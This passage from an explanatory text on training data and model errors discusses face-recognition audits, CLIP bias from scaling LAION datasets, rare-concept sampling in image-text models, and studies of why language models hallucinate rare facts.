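More varied training data was probably part of the cause, since IBM and Microsoft both stressed the role of data when they announced their updates. But the companies did not disclose their training sets, and they may have changed their algorithms too. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit didn't cover, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women in 2018. Nobody had measured their earlier versions on these photographs, so their results don't show what would have happened without the audit.

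IBM's program also reported a confidence score. In 2017, the score was close to 1 for people with lighter skin and mostly between about 0.75 and 1 for darker-skinned women, the group it misclassified most often. Those lower scores were still too high, because the program was right about only 65% of darker-skinned women.

After its update, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the auditors found 17%. As Raji and Buolamwini (2022) explain in *Actionable Auditing, Revisited*, IBM had counted only the answers to which its program gave more than 99% confidence. This removed most of the errors from the reported figure, but users would still receive the less confident answers unless they applied the same cut-off.

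Collecting the missing data can also harm the people it is meant to help. IBM later built a more diverse face dataset from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

### Repeating 27 images of a rare aircraft

In *Not All Confusion Is Equal*, Huang and Mayer (2026) studied a program that identifies aircraft in satellite images. Only 27 training images showed the ARJ21, a regional jet, and the program never labeled a test image as an ARJ21. To try to fix this without collecting new images, they repeated those 27 about ten times in each pass through the training data.

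The program then began to recognise the ARJ21. Its average precision for the jet, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the program finds more of the aircraft with fewer false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.139 on the test images. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the program failed to identify any Boeing 777s both before and after. A score of 0.139 is still poor, and the experiment doesn't show how much better 270 different images would have worked.

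The effect on the model's uncertainty is harder to interpret. A common way to measure uncertainty is to create several versions of a model that are all plausible given the training data, then check how much they disagree. Huang and Mayer created 16 versions of the last layer. Before the change, these versions disagreed little about the ARJ21 because they all consistently ruled it out, so the measured uncertainty was low even though the model always got this aircraft wrong.

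Huang and Mayer therefore also measured the uncertainty in the ARJ21's bias term, the part of its score that doesn't depend on the image. This uncertainty fell by 12.5% after the repetition but rose for the nine other categories. The measure depends almost entirely on how many training examples a type has, so part of the fall may come from counting the copies as new evidence. Disagreement between the 16 versions, however, rose slightly as the ARJ21 became a serious candidate, from 0.084 to 0.101 for the pair they could compare, which suggests that the model had become less certain about the jet.

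### What more examples cannot remove

Wrong labels are one of several causes of the floor in the scaling law. Suppose everyone in a small group who has a certain blood result has a disease, but doctors record the disease for only 70% of them. A model trained on unlimited records predicts a 70% chance of disease for these people. Its yes-or-no answer is right for all of them, but its probability is 30 percentage points too low.

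If the doctors record the disease for only 40% of these patients, the model predicts with 60% confidence that each of them is healthy. A small sample might contain mostly recorded cases and lead to the right answer, but a large one almost never will. The error would appear to be 40% on test records from the same doctors, when it is really 100%. *Representation Matters* similarly warns that choosing the best mix of groups does not help if the labels misrepresent one of them.

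Missing features also limit how far more examples can reduce error, as in the clinic model that ignores travel. In the satellite images, the Airbus A330 and the Boeing 787 are almost the same size, so more examples won't make size a better clue. The program must use finer details of their appearance to tell them apart.

Poor measurement has a similar effect. The two versions of the A330 differ in length by about 5 metres, but lengths measured from the images are typically off by about 3.7 metres. Huang and Mayer calculate that even the best possible cut-off would put about 26% of these aircraft in the wrong category. More images would locate that cut-off more precisely but would not make the individual measurements more accurate. They had proposed splitting the A330 label in two as a remedy, but doing so made no measurable difference.

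It is hard to tell from a learning curve how close a model is to its floor. *Representation Matters* estimated the floor for reviews of fantasy books as an average error of zero stars, with a standard deviation of 0.72 stars. A high error can also be mistaken for a floor. In the first face audit, Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern of errors in the South African photographs, where lighting and image quality were consistent. This suggests that the pattern was not simply due to cameras often exposing darker skin badly, and Microsoft later removed most of its gap on the same set of photographs.

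## Scaling image-text models from 400 million to 100 billion pairs

Image-text models learn from pictures that people have already captioned on the web. Nobody has to label each example, so the training sets can be far larger than those for birds, patients or aircraft. Some evidence shows that adding more pairs worsens errors on particular groups, and some shows that it improves performance most on rare kinds of input.

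### How the model picks a label

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, is the best-known model of this type. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. In training, the model gets a batch of images and captions and has to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. The loss is the log loss on those choices, so training moves the lists for an image and its own caption closer together and the lists for mismatched pairs further apart.

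To classify a new picture, a user writes a caption for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a dog". The model measures the cosine similarity c between the picture and each caption, a number between −1 and 1 that is higher when two lists point in more similar directions. It then converts the similarities into probabilities:

probability of label k = e^(100 × c_k) / [e^(100 × c_1) + … + e^(100 × c_K)].

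The factor of 100 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. A label with a similarity 0.01 higher than another's gets 2.7 times its probability, and one with a similarity 0.03 higher gets 20 times its probability. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the model has to divide that total among the labels it is given, even if none fits.

### "Criminal" as a label for ordinary faces

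LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en are public datasets of 400 million and 2.3 billion image-caption pairs from the web. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared two models of the same design, one trained on each dataset, from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The test images were 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt. Each model had to label each portrait as "human being", "criminal", "thief", "suspicious person", "animal" or one of three kinds of ape.

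A portrait cannot show that someone is a criminal, so any probability a model gives that label is a mistake. With the larger dataset, the model chose "criminal" for Black people's faces more often and with more confidence. The label's mean score rose from 0.22 to 0.65 for Black men and from 0.22 to 0.45 for Black women. It was the top label for 77% of Black men, up from 14%, and for 41% of Black women, up from 21%. Meanwhile, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, rose from 73.9% to 75.4%.

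A second audit, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 OpenCLIP models on the same portraits and found a more complicated pattern. The table shows how often "criminal" was the top label for the three network designs that were trained on both datasets. The first two have about 150 million parameters each, and the third has 428 million.

| Network | Black men | Black women | Latino men | White men |
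|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89% → 49% | 44% → 33% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% |
| ViT-B/32 | 99% → 80% | 81% → 8% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% |
| ViT-L/14 | 12% → 77% | 21% → 41% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% |

(The figures for 400 million pairs combine several saved versions of each network, so they differ slightly from the 2023 ones.)

The larger dataset made the error much more common in the large network and less common in both small ones. The choice of network mattered even more than the data. Among networks trained on the same 400 million pairs, the rate for Black men ranged from 12% to 99%. When the Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced the audit, it claimed that larger datasets make the label more likely for people of color, but this was true of only one of the three networks.

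### Forced choice and changed data

As the dataset grew, the share of Black men the large network labeled "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points, while the share labeled "suspicious person" fell by 65 and the share labeled "human being" rose by 1. At least 79% of these men already had one of the two offensive labels before the dataset grew, so the change was mostly from one offensive label to the other. Correct answers fell mainly for women. The share labeled "human being" fell by 56 points for White women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women, but rose by 50 for Asian men.

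The scores are also very sensitive to small changes. If the other similarities stay fixed, raising a face's similarity to "a photo of a criminal" by 0.019 lifts the score from 0.22 to 0.65. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that replacing "human being" with a synonym, or rewording the caption, could reverse the results. They argue that they avoided such choices by copying seven of the labels from OpenAI's test of CLIP and the wording from standard example code. That answers the suspicion that they picked the labels to get a result, but it doesn't show that the result would hold with other labels.

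The filtering threshold and the length of training also changed along with the volume of data. LAION's curators used an existing CLIP model to keep pairs whose image and caption were similar enough, with a cut-off of 0.30 for the smaller dataset and 0.28 for the larger one. In the 2023 audit, an automatic detector flagged 0.298% of captions in a sample of the smaller dataset as hateful and 0.344% in a sample of the larger. Applied to the full datasets, those rates imply about 1.2 million and 8 million captions. The large network also trained for longer, on roughly 32 billion examples (counting repeats) instead of 12.8 billion. The audits therefore compare two training recipes, and their results don't show how much of the difference came from having more pairs.

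Other portraits gave a different result. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *A Comprehensive Social Bias Audit of Contrastive Vision–Language Models*, ran OpenCLIP models on two more face sets, with different candidate captions. When the training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, the share of faces that the large network gave a crime label stayed at 3% in the first set and fell from 8% to 7% in the second. But the label was spread less evenly across racial groups. In the first set, for an average pair of groups, one group got the label about 3.8 times as often as the other with the smaller dataset and 5.0 times as often with the larger. In the second set, the ratio rose from 3.2 to 5.6. The gap between men and women widened in one set and narrowed in the other. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that every measure of bias got worse with more data, but several figures in their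 results table fell.

Two related studies also found more bias with more data. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) reports that the structure of CLIP models' snap judgements of faces resembled people's more closely when the models were trained on larger datasets. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) found that extending CLIP to more languages improved its matching of images to captions but strengthened gender stereotypes, even in English. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises tests on more than 70,000 videos, where larger networks gave harmful labels with higher confidence, though the tests compared model sizes rather than amounts of data.

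### How far model bias follows the captions

If these associations come from the captions, counts of words and people in the dataset should predict them. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) made these counts in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, using automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of 200 million people in the dataset's images. For race, the classifier agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

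They then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Men's share of the people in the matching images was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole. Black people's share was 51% higher, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was 206% higher, and White people's share was 22% lower.

For gender, the counts predicted the models' behaviour well. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", the researchers calculated how often images captioned with the word showed women. They compared this with how much closer a CLIP model placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A linear fit to the counts explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test pictures. For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

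The counts don't explain the audit results very well. White people appear less often than expected beside crime words in LAION-400M, yet the large network's "criminal" rate for White men rose from 8% to 61% when the dataset grew. The larger dataset may have different associations, but Girrbach and colleagues annotated only the smaller one. Their correlation also compares words within a single dataset, so it shows where a bias comes from but not how five times as many pairs would change it. If women make up the same share of "sailor" pictures in a larger dataset, the model would probably learn about the same association.

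### A hundred billion pairs from one mixture

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that changed only the number of distinct image-text pairs. The researchers collected 100 billion pairs from the web with almost no filtering, then drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. Every model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, with 100 passes through the smallest set, ten through the middle one or one through the full set, so the amount of computation was equal. The table gives error rates in per cent for the largest of three networks.

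| Task | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Finding the caption for a picture (COCO) | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Placing a household photograph geographically (Dollar Street) | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Finding the picture for an English caption | 58.2 | 56.4 | 55.8 |
| Finding the picture for a Bengali caption | 94.2 | 76.4 | 72.4 |
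| Finding the picture for a Telugu caption | 98.2 | 84.4 | 79.6 |
| Finding the picture for a Māori caption | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 |

Performance on Western-centred benchmarks such as ImageNet and COCO did not change significantly overall between 10 and 100 billion pairs (p = 0.9). Performance on tests of cultural diversity improved significantly (p = 0.002), and languages with little data gained more than the others. Models have less room to improve on tasks they already do well, which could explain part of the contrast, but Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's starting level and its gain across 36 languages.

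The Telugu result separates a language's share of the data from its number of distinct examples. Telugu makes up 0.036% of the data, so each model trained on about 36 million Telugu examples, counting repeats, and the language had the same weight in the loss every time. Only the number of distinct examples changed, from about 360,000 to 36 million. The models learned much more from new examples than from repeats. Māori makes up about 0.001% of the data, or roughly a million pairs even in the full dataset, and the model still failed on more than 99% of captions.

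The researchers increased the share of training examples in each of seven rare languages, including Māori and Telugu, to 1%. Average performance rose considerably on those languages and fell slightly on the common ones.

Training on more of the same mixture did not weaken stereotypes. When the largest network labeled random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female", it chose "male" 87% of the time with 1 billion pairs, 85% with 10 billion and 87% with 100 billion. Its associations between gender and occupations didn't weaken either. The gap in accuracy between household objects from the richest and poorest homes was 32 to 33 percentage points at every dataset size, although gaps between world regions narrowed a little. The stereotype results are as expected from the caption counts. They contrast with the large swings in the LAION audits, where the mixture and the training recipe changed too.

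The researchers used a CLIP model to select the 5 billion English pairs whose images and captions matched best, and compared them with 5 billion random English pairs. The filtered set gave better results on Western-centred tasks but worse results on cultural diversity. A second filter, which they trained on the unfiltered web data, also reduced diversity. This is probably because a filter gives a low score to a pair when it doesn't recognise what the picture shows, so it removes unfamiliar subjects along with bad captions. The looser cut-off for LAION's larger dataset may have let in more unusual pictures as well as more hateful text.

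### Accuracy rises with the logarithm of frequency

Several studies, which Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*, have found that a CLIP model's accuracy on a category grows roughly in line with the logarithm of that category's frequency in the training data:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training pairs).

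Each tenfold increase in the number of pairs then adds the same number of percentage points, b. Suppose b is 15, and the model recognises a concept with 1,000 pairs 20% of the time and one with a million pairs 65% of the time. If the whole dataset grows tenfold, those figures rise to 35% and 80%, but the gap is still 45 points. An engineer could raise the rare concept from 20% to 65% by making the whole dataset 1,000 times as large, or by collecting 999,000 more pairs of that concept alone.

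The formula can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and it doesn't fit every task. In the DeepMind experiment, the error in placing household photographs fell by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase in data (5.5 points, then 5.4), but the error for Telugu captions fell by 13.8 points and then by 4.8. Frequency may not fully explain accuracy either, because rare things may be harder to recognise or have worse captions. Changing how often a model trains on the rare pictures in a fixed collection is a better test of whether frequency is the cause.

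### Training on rare concepts more often

Liang and colleagues did this with a method called DynamiCS. It sorts the training images into up to 50,000 clusters of similar pictures. In each pass through the data, the number of examples it draws from a cluster of size c is proportional to

c^α, with α = 0.2.

With α = 1 this would be ordinary random sampling, and with α = 0 every cluster would contribute equally. With α = 0.2, a cluster of a million pictures contributes only about four times as many examples as a cluster of a thousand. Small clusters contribute some pictures more than once, and large ones contribute a different selection in each pass.

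Two models trained on LAION-400M each saw 1.4 billion examples, counting repeats. On a test of 290 rare categories, the model trained on a random half of the data got 31.9% accuracy, and the model trained with DynamiCS got 42.1%. ImageNet accuracy was also higher with DynamiCS, at 65.0% compared with 59.8%. An OpenCLIP model trained on nine times as many examples got 39.1% on the rare categories and 67.1% on ImageNet.

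Most of the gain came from the change in proportions. In a similar comparison on another dataset, drawing a new random half of the data for each pass raised rare-category accuracy by 0.7 points over a fixed half, while rebalancing a fixed selection raised it by 8.2 points. On that dataset, favouring small clusters raised accuracy on bird species from 50.7% to 65.2% but lowered accuracy on car models from 83.7% to 74.7%.

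It is possible to go too far towards rarity. In a smaller trial, accuracy on the rare categories was 13.4% with α = 1, 20.2% with α = 0.2 and 19.5% with α = 0. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, show the danger more clearly. They break each image down into visual concepts, such as a beak, a texture or a bird feeder, and choose a subset S of the images that gives a high total for

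sum over concepts of log(1 + support for the concept in S).

A concept's support is the total strength with which it appears in the chosen images. Raising support from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the overall score, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.01, so the method soon starts choosing images with concepts that the subset lacks. It also favours images with similar neighbours, because an isolated image may just be odd.

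The researchers used it to pick a tenth of a 12-million-pair dataset and trained a CLIP model on that subset. The model reached 6.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 3.6% for a random tenth and 32.4% for the full dataset. Choosing the examples this way made up for only a little of the missing data.

On a dataset of bird photographs, again with a tenth of the images, accuracy was 35.6% when the images were chosen at random and 42.9% with the full method. Removing the method's preference for images with neighbours lowered its accuracy to 37.9%. Choosing images purely by how rare their concepts were did worse than random choice, at 33.1%.

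One of the rare concepts was a human hand, which appears in 160 of the 23,929 training photographs. The random tenth included 20 of them, and the chosen tenth included 60, spread over more species. Accuracy on test photographs with a prominent hand was 28.6% after training on the random tenth and 51.4% after training on the chosen tenth. Those percentages match 10 and 18 correct answers out of 35, so the gain may come from eight photographs. The photographs showed ordinary birds in a rare setting, so a dataset with equal numbers of every species could still lack such examples.

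### Familiar pictures with one detail changed

Some inputs are rare because they contradict something very common. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests whether models that answer questions about images can count correctly when a familiar subject has been altered, for example when a dog has five legs. If a model answers "four", it has relied more on what it learned about dogs in general than on the picture.

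Such an answer can also be very confident. Suppose training leads a model to treat four legs as 10,000 times as likely as five before it processes the picture, and the picture favours five by 100 to 1. The model will still answer "four" with 99% confidence. The same expectation would help it with nearly every real photograph of a dog, for instance when a chair hides one leg.

These tests show a prior overriding the input, but they don't show the effect of adding data, because they compare one finished model's answers on ordinary and altered pictures. More photographs of ordinary dogs might strengthen the model's expectation of four legs, but more data might also make it better at recognizing details in a picture. To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to give the same altered pictures to models that differ only in the number of training pairs, like the three DeepMind models.

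## Rare facts and common ones in language models

A written question can create the same conflict as a picture of a five-legged dog, because the usual answer to similar wording may be wrong for that question. Language models learn from text in which some facts appear constantly and others only once. Common facts can interfere with rare ones in several ways, and models are more confident in some of the resulting errors than in others.

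A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The first stage of training, called pretraining, minimises the log loss of these predictions over a huge collection of text and produces a base model. Engineers then adjust the base model to answer questions and follow instructions, which is called post-training. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement in a model's output.

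### When a common answer displaces a rare one

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on sets of similar facts, some common and some rare. In one set, five questions about where an event took place have the answer "Dubai", and a sixth has the answer "Istanbul". The six questions differ only in the event they describe. Knowledge overshadowing occurs when the model also answers "Dubai" to the sixth question.

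The researchers measure this with the relative hallucination rate:

R is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by how often it gives the common answer to the common questions.

R is 0 if the model never gives the common answer to the rare question, and 1 if it ignores the words that distinguish the two kinds of question. With m common statements for every n rare ones, the paper's log-linear law is

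R = a × log(P/P₀), where P = m/n,

and a and P₀ are constants estimated from the results. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount to R. The law can hold only over a limited range, because R has a ceiling near 1. R also rose with the logarithm of two other quantities: the length of the question relative to its distinguishing words, and the size of the model.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to models trained from scratch on sentences of random tokens, at ratios of 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1. They then used the law to predict how often models would make the same mistake after fine-tuning on ordinary sentences, many of them about invented events. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, which would be 4 percentage points for an actual rate of 50%.

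The ratio could have risen because common statements became more numerous or because rare ones became fewer. The paper's appendix indicates that the researchers added common statements. In the ordinary-language data, a 2:1 set has two common statements and one rare one, and a 5:1 set has five and one. Ten sets at each of the six ratios, each with one rare statement, would contain

10 × (3 + 6 + 11 + 26 + 51 + 101) = 1,980 statements,

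which is exactly the total the appendix gives for each task. For the random-token data, with 100 sets per ratio, the same sum gives 19,800, but the appendix lists 11,800, so it is less certain that the rare count stayed fixed there.

At least in the fine-tuning runs, adding only majority data made the model confuse the rare fact with the common ones more often, even though every pass through the data included the rare fact. The clinic model that ignores travel corresponds to R = 1 at every ratio. Zhang and colleagues' models could use the distinguishing words, but used them less as the ratio grew.

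Zhang and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralise from the common statements. They support this with a mathematical bound on the error for these statements that shrinks as their number grows. The bound doesn't cover the rare statement, so the evidence that the model's error on it rises comes from the experiments.

Changing how the model chose its answer could sometimes recover the rare fact without further training. The researchers hid the distinguishing words, measured how probable each answer was without them, and favoured the answers whose probability fell most. Suppose a question asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning. One name has probability 0.30 with the word "African" and 0.40 without it, while another has 0.05 with it and 0.005 without. The method picks the second name, because the word makes it ten times as probable. This raised the accuracy of one model,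 Mistral-7B, on the random-token facts from 21.6% to 49.5%.

### How confident the wrong answers are

R counts wrong answers but doesn't show how confident the model was in them. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in *Popular but Wrong* by asking up to six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They took the average probability of the tokens in an answer as the model's confidence. When the answer was wrong, confidence still averaged 0.765.

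The researchers couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they used Wikipedia to estimate how common each answer was. They measured popularity by the number of language editions that cover the person or place, and co-occurrence by the number of articles that mention it together with the subject of the question. For films and songs, every model tended to be more confident in wrong answers with higher co-occurrence. The correlations, which control for popularity, ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. For basketball players they were between −0.10 and 0.04, probably because few articles mention a player together with any particular city.

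This relation was no weaker in larger models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it was about as strong at 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion. But the study can't show that frequent mentions cause the confidence, and all the models it tested are now old.

Ni and colleagues also conclude that models tend to replace the right answer with a more popular one, but the evidence for this is mixed. The table shows median popularity when ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answered wrongly.

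| Question | Right answer | ChatGPT's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Film director | 21 | 5 |
| Song performer | 31.5 | 39 |
| Player's birthplace | 75 | 186 |

Between 40% and 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right one, but chance alone would produce about 50%. The tendency toward more popular answers is clear only for birthplaces, where ChatGPT defaulted to a few well-known cities.

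A test of newer models seems to contradict the idea that fame misleads them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, assembled 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists except for one fact, which ruled out one of them. Four models had to choose the right name, once with little reasoning and once with more. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, yet all four models made fewer errors on those questions at both reasoning levels. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 8.2% of them and 13.5% of the others. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 17.4% and 34.2%, respectively.

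The format of the test may explain this result. To rule out a scientist, a model must recall a fact about that scientist, which is easier if the scientist is famous. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to specific associations, such as between a person and an award or field, though they didn't measure how often these appear in training data. Their explanation fits the other two studies. In *Popular but Wrong*, for films and songs, models' confidence followed co-occurrence more consistently than fame, and overshadowing depends on how often an answer follows particular wording. A famous name is therefore most likely to mislead a model when it often appears with the words in the question.

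Strong associations also make errors harder to detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) blocked information about a question's subject from reaching the answer partway through a model's calculations. They called a wrong answer "associated" if blocking this information changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer. One example would be naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, because the two often appear together in text.

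The table shows how the answers of one model, Llama 3 8B, depended on how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least read | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most read | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The model made far fewer errors on well-known subjects, but associated errors made up 29% of them, compared with about 1% on obscure subjects. Methods that try to detect hallucinations from the model's internal activity or confidence had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors, where 0.5 is chance. When Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong, it learned to decline 82% of the questions that led to other errors but only 33% of those that led to associated errors.

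### Why a model may learn no rare facts at all

A rare fact can also be lost when no similar fact competes with it, because a model can store only a limited amount of its training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), using invented biographies that each gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. They trained models from scratch on a mix of these biographies and ordinary web text. They counted a fact as learned if the model could complete a sentence about it exactly.

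A model with 410 million parameters, trained on a mixture containing 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost none of the facts in them when biographies made up 30% of the text. When they made up 40%, it recalled 80% of the facts. Gu and colleagues call this kind of jump a phase transition and found similar jumps in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model's recall was still near zero after about 3,000 exposures to each of 320,000 biographies. A 410-million-parameter model's recall was also near zero at a 20% share after about 200 exposures to each biography, but at a 40% share it reached 80% after half as many. The biographies' share of the text therefore mattered more than the number of exposures.

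Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a knapsack problem. A fully trained model uses its limited capacity for whatever lowers the average loss most, and capacity used for biographies can't store patterns in the web text. Suppose biographies make up 30% of the data. If the next bit of capacity would lower the average loss by 4 (in arbitrary units) when used for biographies and by 5 when used for web text, the model stores no biographies.

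Raising the biographies' share of the mixture from 30% to 40% increases the value of storing them from 4 to 5.3. The web text's share falls from 70% to 60%, which lowers its value from 5 to 4.3, so biographies become the better use of capacity. Because the biographies are all equally common, they all become worth storing at the same point. Repeating the whole mixture more often changes neither value, so longer training doesn't help a model that has already made the best use of its capacity.

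The argument also predicts how the threshold depends on model size. Suppose the lowest possible loss on web text for a model of capacity M is

C + A × M^(−k).

One more unit of capacity then lowers this loss by kA × M^(−k−1), which shrinks as the model grows. A fact becomes worth storing when its frequency in the whole mixture exceeds roughly that amount, so

threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(k+1).

Gu and colleagues estimated k as 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. To test this, they divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of differing frequency and found the frequency at which recall fell below 80% in models of several sizes. The measured exponent was 1.152. These two exponents imply that a model ten times as large can learn facts 14 to 19 times rarer. Three families of existing models (Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2) showed a similar trend when Wikipedia page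 views were used to estimate frequency, although the exponent varied between families.

Discarding some of the biographies can help a model learn more facts. If the biographies' share of the text stays the same, the model sees each remaining one more often, which can raise its frequency above the threshold. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies at shares its designers considered acceptable. Its accuracy rose to 24% when the researchers kept 25% of the biographies, to 37% when they kept 50%, and to 40% when they kept 56%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell to near zero.

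Here researchers discarded some rare facts to help the model learn others, so it could not learn the discarded ones. In the bird photographs, they had discarded only majority images to help a rare group. A less drastic method is to add shorter versions of the same facts, so that the facts appear more often without taking up much text. Discarding half of a set of Wikipedia biographies quadrupled the number of facts a model learned. Adding short summaries, equal to 30% of the original text, raised that number about twentyfold while the biographies' share of the training text stayed the same.

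In real training data, the jump would be less visible. The invented biographies share one format and are equally common, so they reach the threshold together. Real facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so a model's overall accuracy would rise gradually as one fact after another became worth storing.

### Why larger models can look both better and worse

The two sets of experiments appear to disagree about model size. Zhang and colleagues found that common facts overshadow rare ones more in larger models, while Gu and colleagues found that larger models learn rarer facts. Part of the difference could come from the measure, R, which counts only errors in which the model gives the common answer and divides them by the model's success on common facts. The numbers in the table are invented.

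| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare question: right answer | 40% | 60% |
| Rare question: common answer | 20% | 35% |
| Rare question: some other wrong answer | 40% | 5% |
| Common question: right answer | 80% | 100% |
| R | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The larger model answers the rare question more accurately, but its R is higher because more of its errors are the common answer. Zhang and colleagues report only R in their size comparison, so it can't show whether accuracy on the rare facts fell.

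The models were also limited in different ways. Gu and colleagues' small models lacked room for the biographies, so more capacity helped. Zhang and colleagues' random-token dataset had only 11,800 statements. At the usual estimate of about two bits per parameter, these would easily fit in even their smallest model, which had 160 million parameters. Extra capacity could therefore do little for storage, and the rare statement still had to compete with similar ones. The size comparison was also not fully controlled. It used a single ratio, 5:1, and the Pythia and Phi models were fine-tuned on 16 examples at a time and some of the larger models on one.

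On real facts, larger models do better. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the results against publication databases. For the 16 models in their main analysis, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(a log₁₀(parameters) + b log₁₀(publications on the topic) + c),

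where σ is the same S-shaped curve that logistic regression uses. Model size and topic size together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and quality rose with both.

Near the middle of the curve, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were about 0.22 higher for a Llama model ten times as large, and about 0.08 higher for a topic with ten times as many publications. By these estimates, a tenfold increase in model size raised scores about as much as a 600-fold increase in publications on a topic. However, the number of publications is only a rough guide to what was in a model's training data, and each model could give whichever references it reproduced most accurately.

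Larger models still make many errors of detail. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with larger commercial ones. The rate of misunderstanding who or what a question was about fell from 55% in the smaller models to 12% in the larger ones. Errors about specific details fell much less, and about 40% of the larger models' answers contained one false fact.

As models improve, the gap between common and rare facts can also look wider. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested whether models could name who wrote academic papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were more sensitive to a paper's citation count than the older GPT-4o. The S-shaped curve may explain this. A model near the bottom of the curve gets almost everything wrong, so its accuracy hardly differs between famous and obscure papers. The difference is greatest when a model is halfway up, and shrinks again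 near the top. Sensitivity to frequency can therefore grow while accuracy on rare facts improves.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts never appear in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, so a model can't work out a missing one from the others. They use the share of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how many are missing, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

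Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training set concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If the text continued in the same way, about 20% of the next birthday statements would concern people whose birthday had not yet appeared. A model can only guess those dates, and with 365 possibilities it will nearly always be wrong. With at least 99% probability, a base model's error rate is therefore at least

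s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of statements that appear once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration. With s = 20%, E = 364 and N = 100 million, the bound is 18% minus δ. A model may well memorise the facts it saw once. The bound comes from facts it never saw.

The term δ measures the difference between how often the model produces answers it assigns more than a certain probability and how often those answers appear in the training text. Minimising log loss pushes δ towards zero. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because people who write about birthdays usually give a date.

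A base model can make these errors without giving any answer a high probability. It may spread its probability across many dates, but the text it generates gives only one, worded as plainly as a date it has learned. Post-trained models can behave similarly. DeepSeek-V3, asked for Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Such errors sound confident, but repeating the question reveals the uncertainty. The associated errors on well-known subjects are harder to catch because the model's internal signals resemble those of correct recall.

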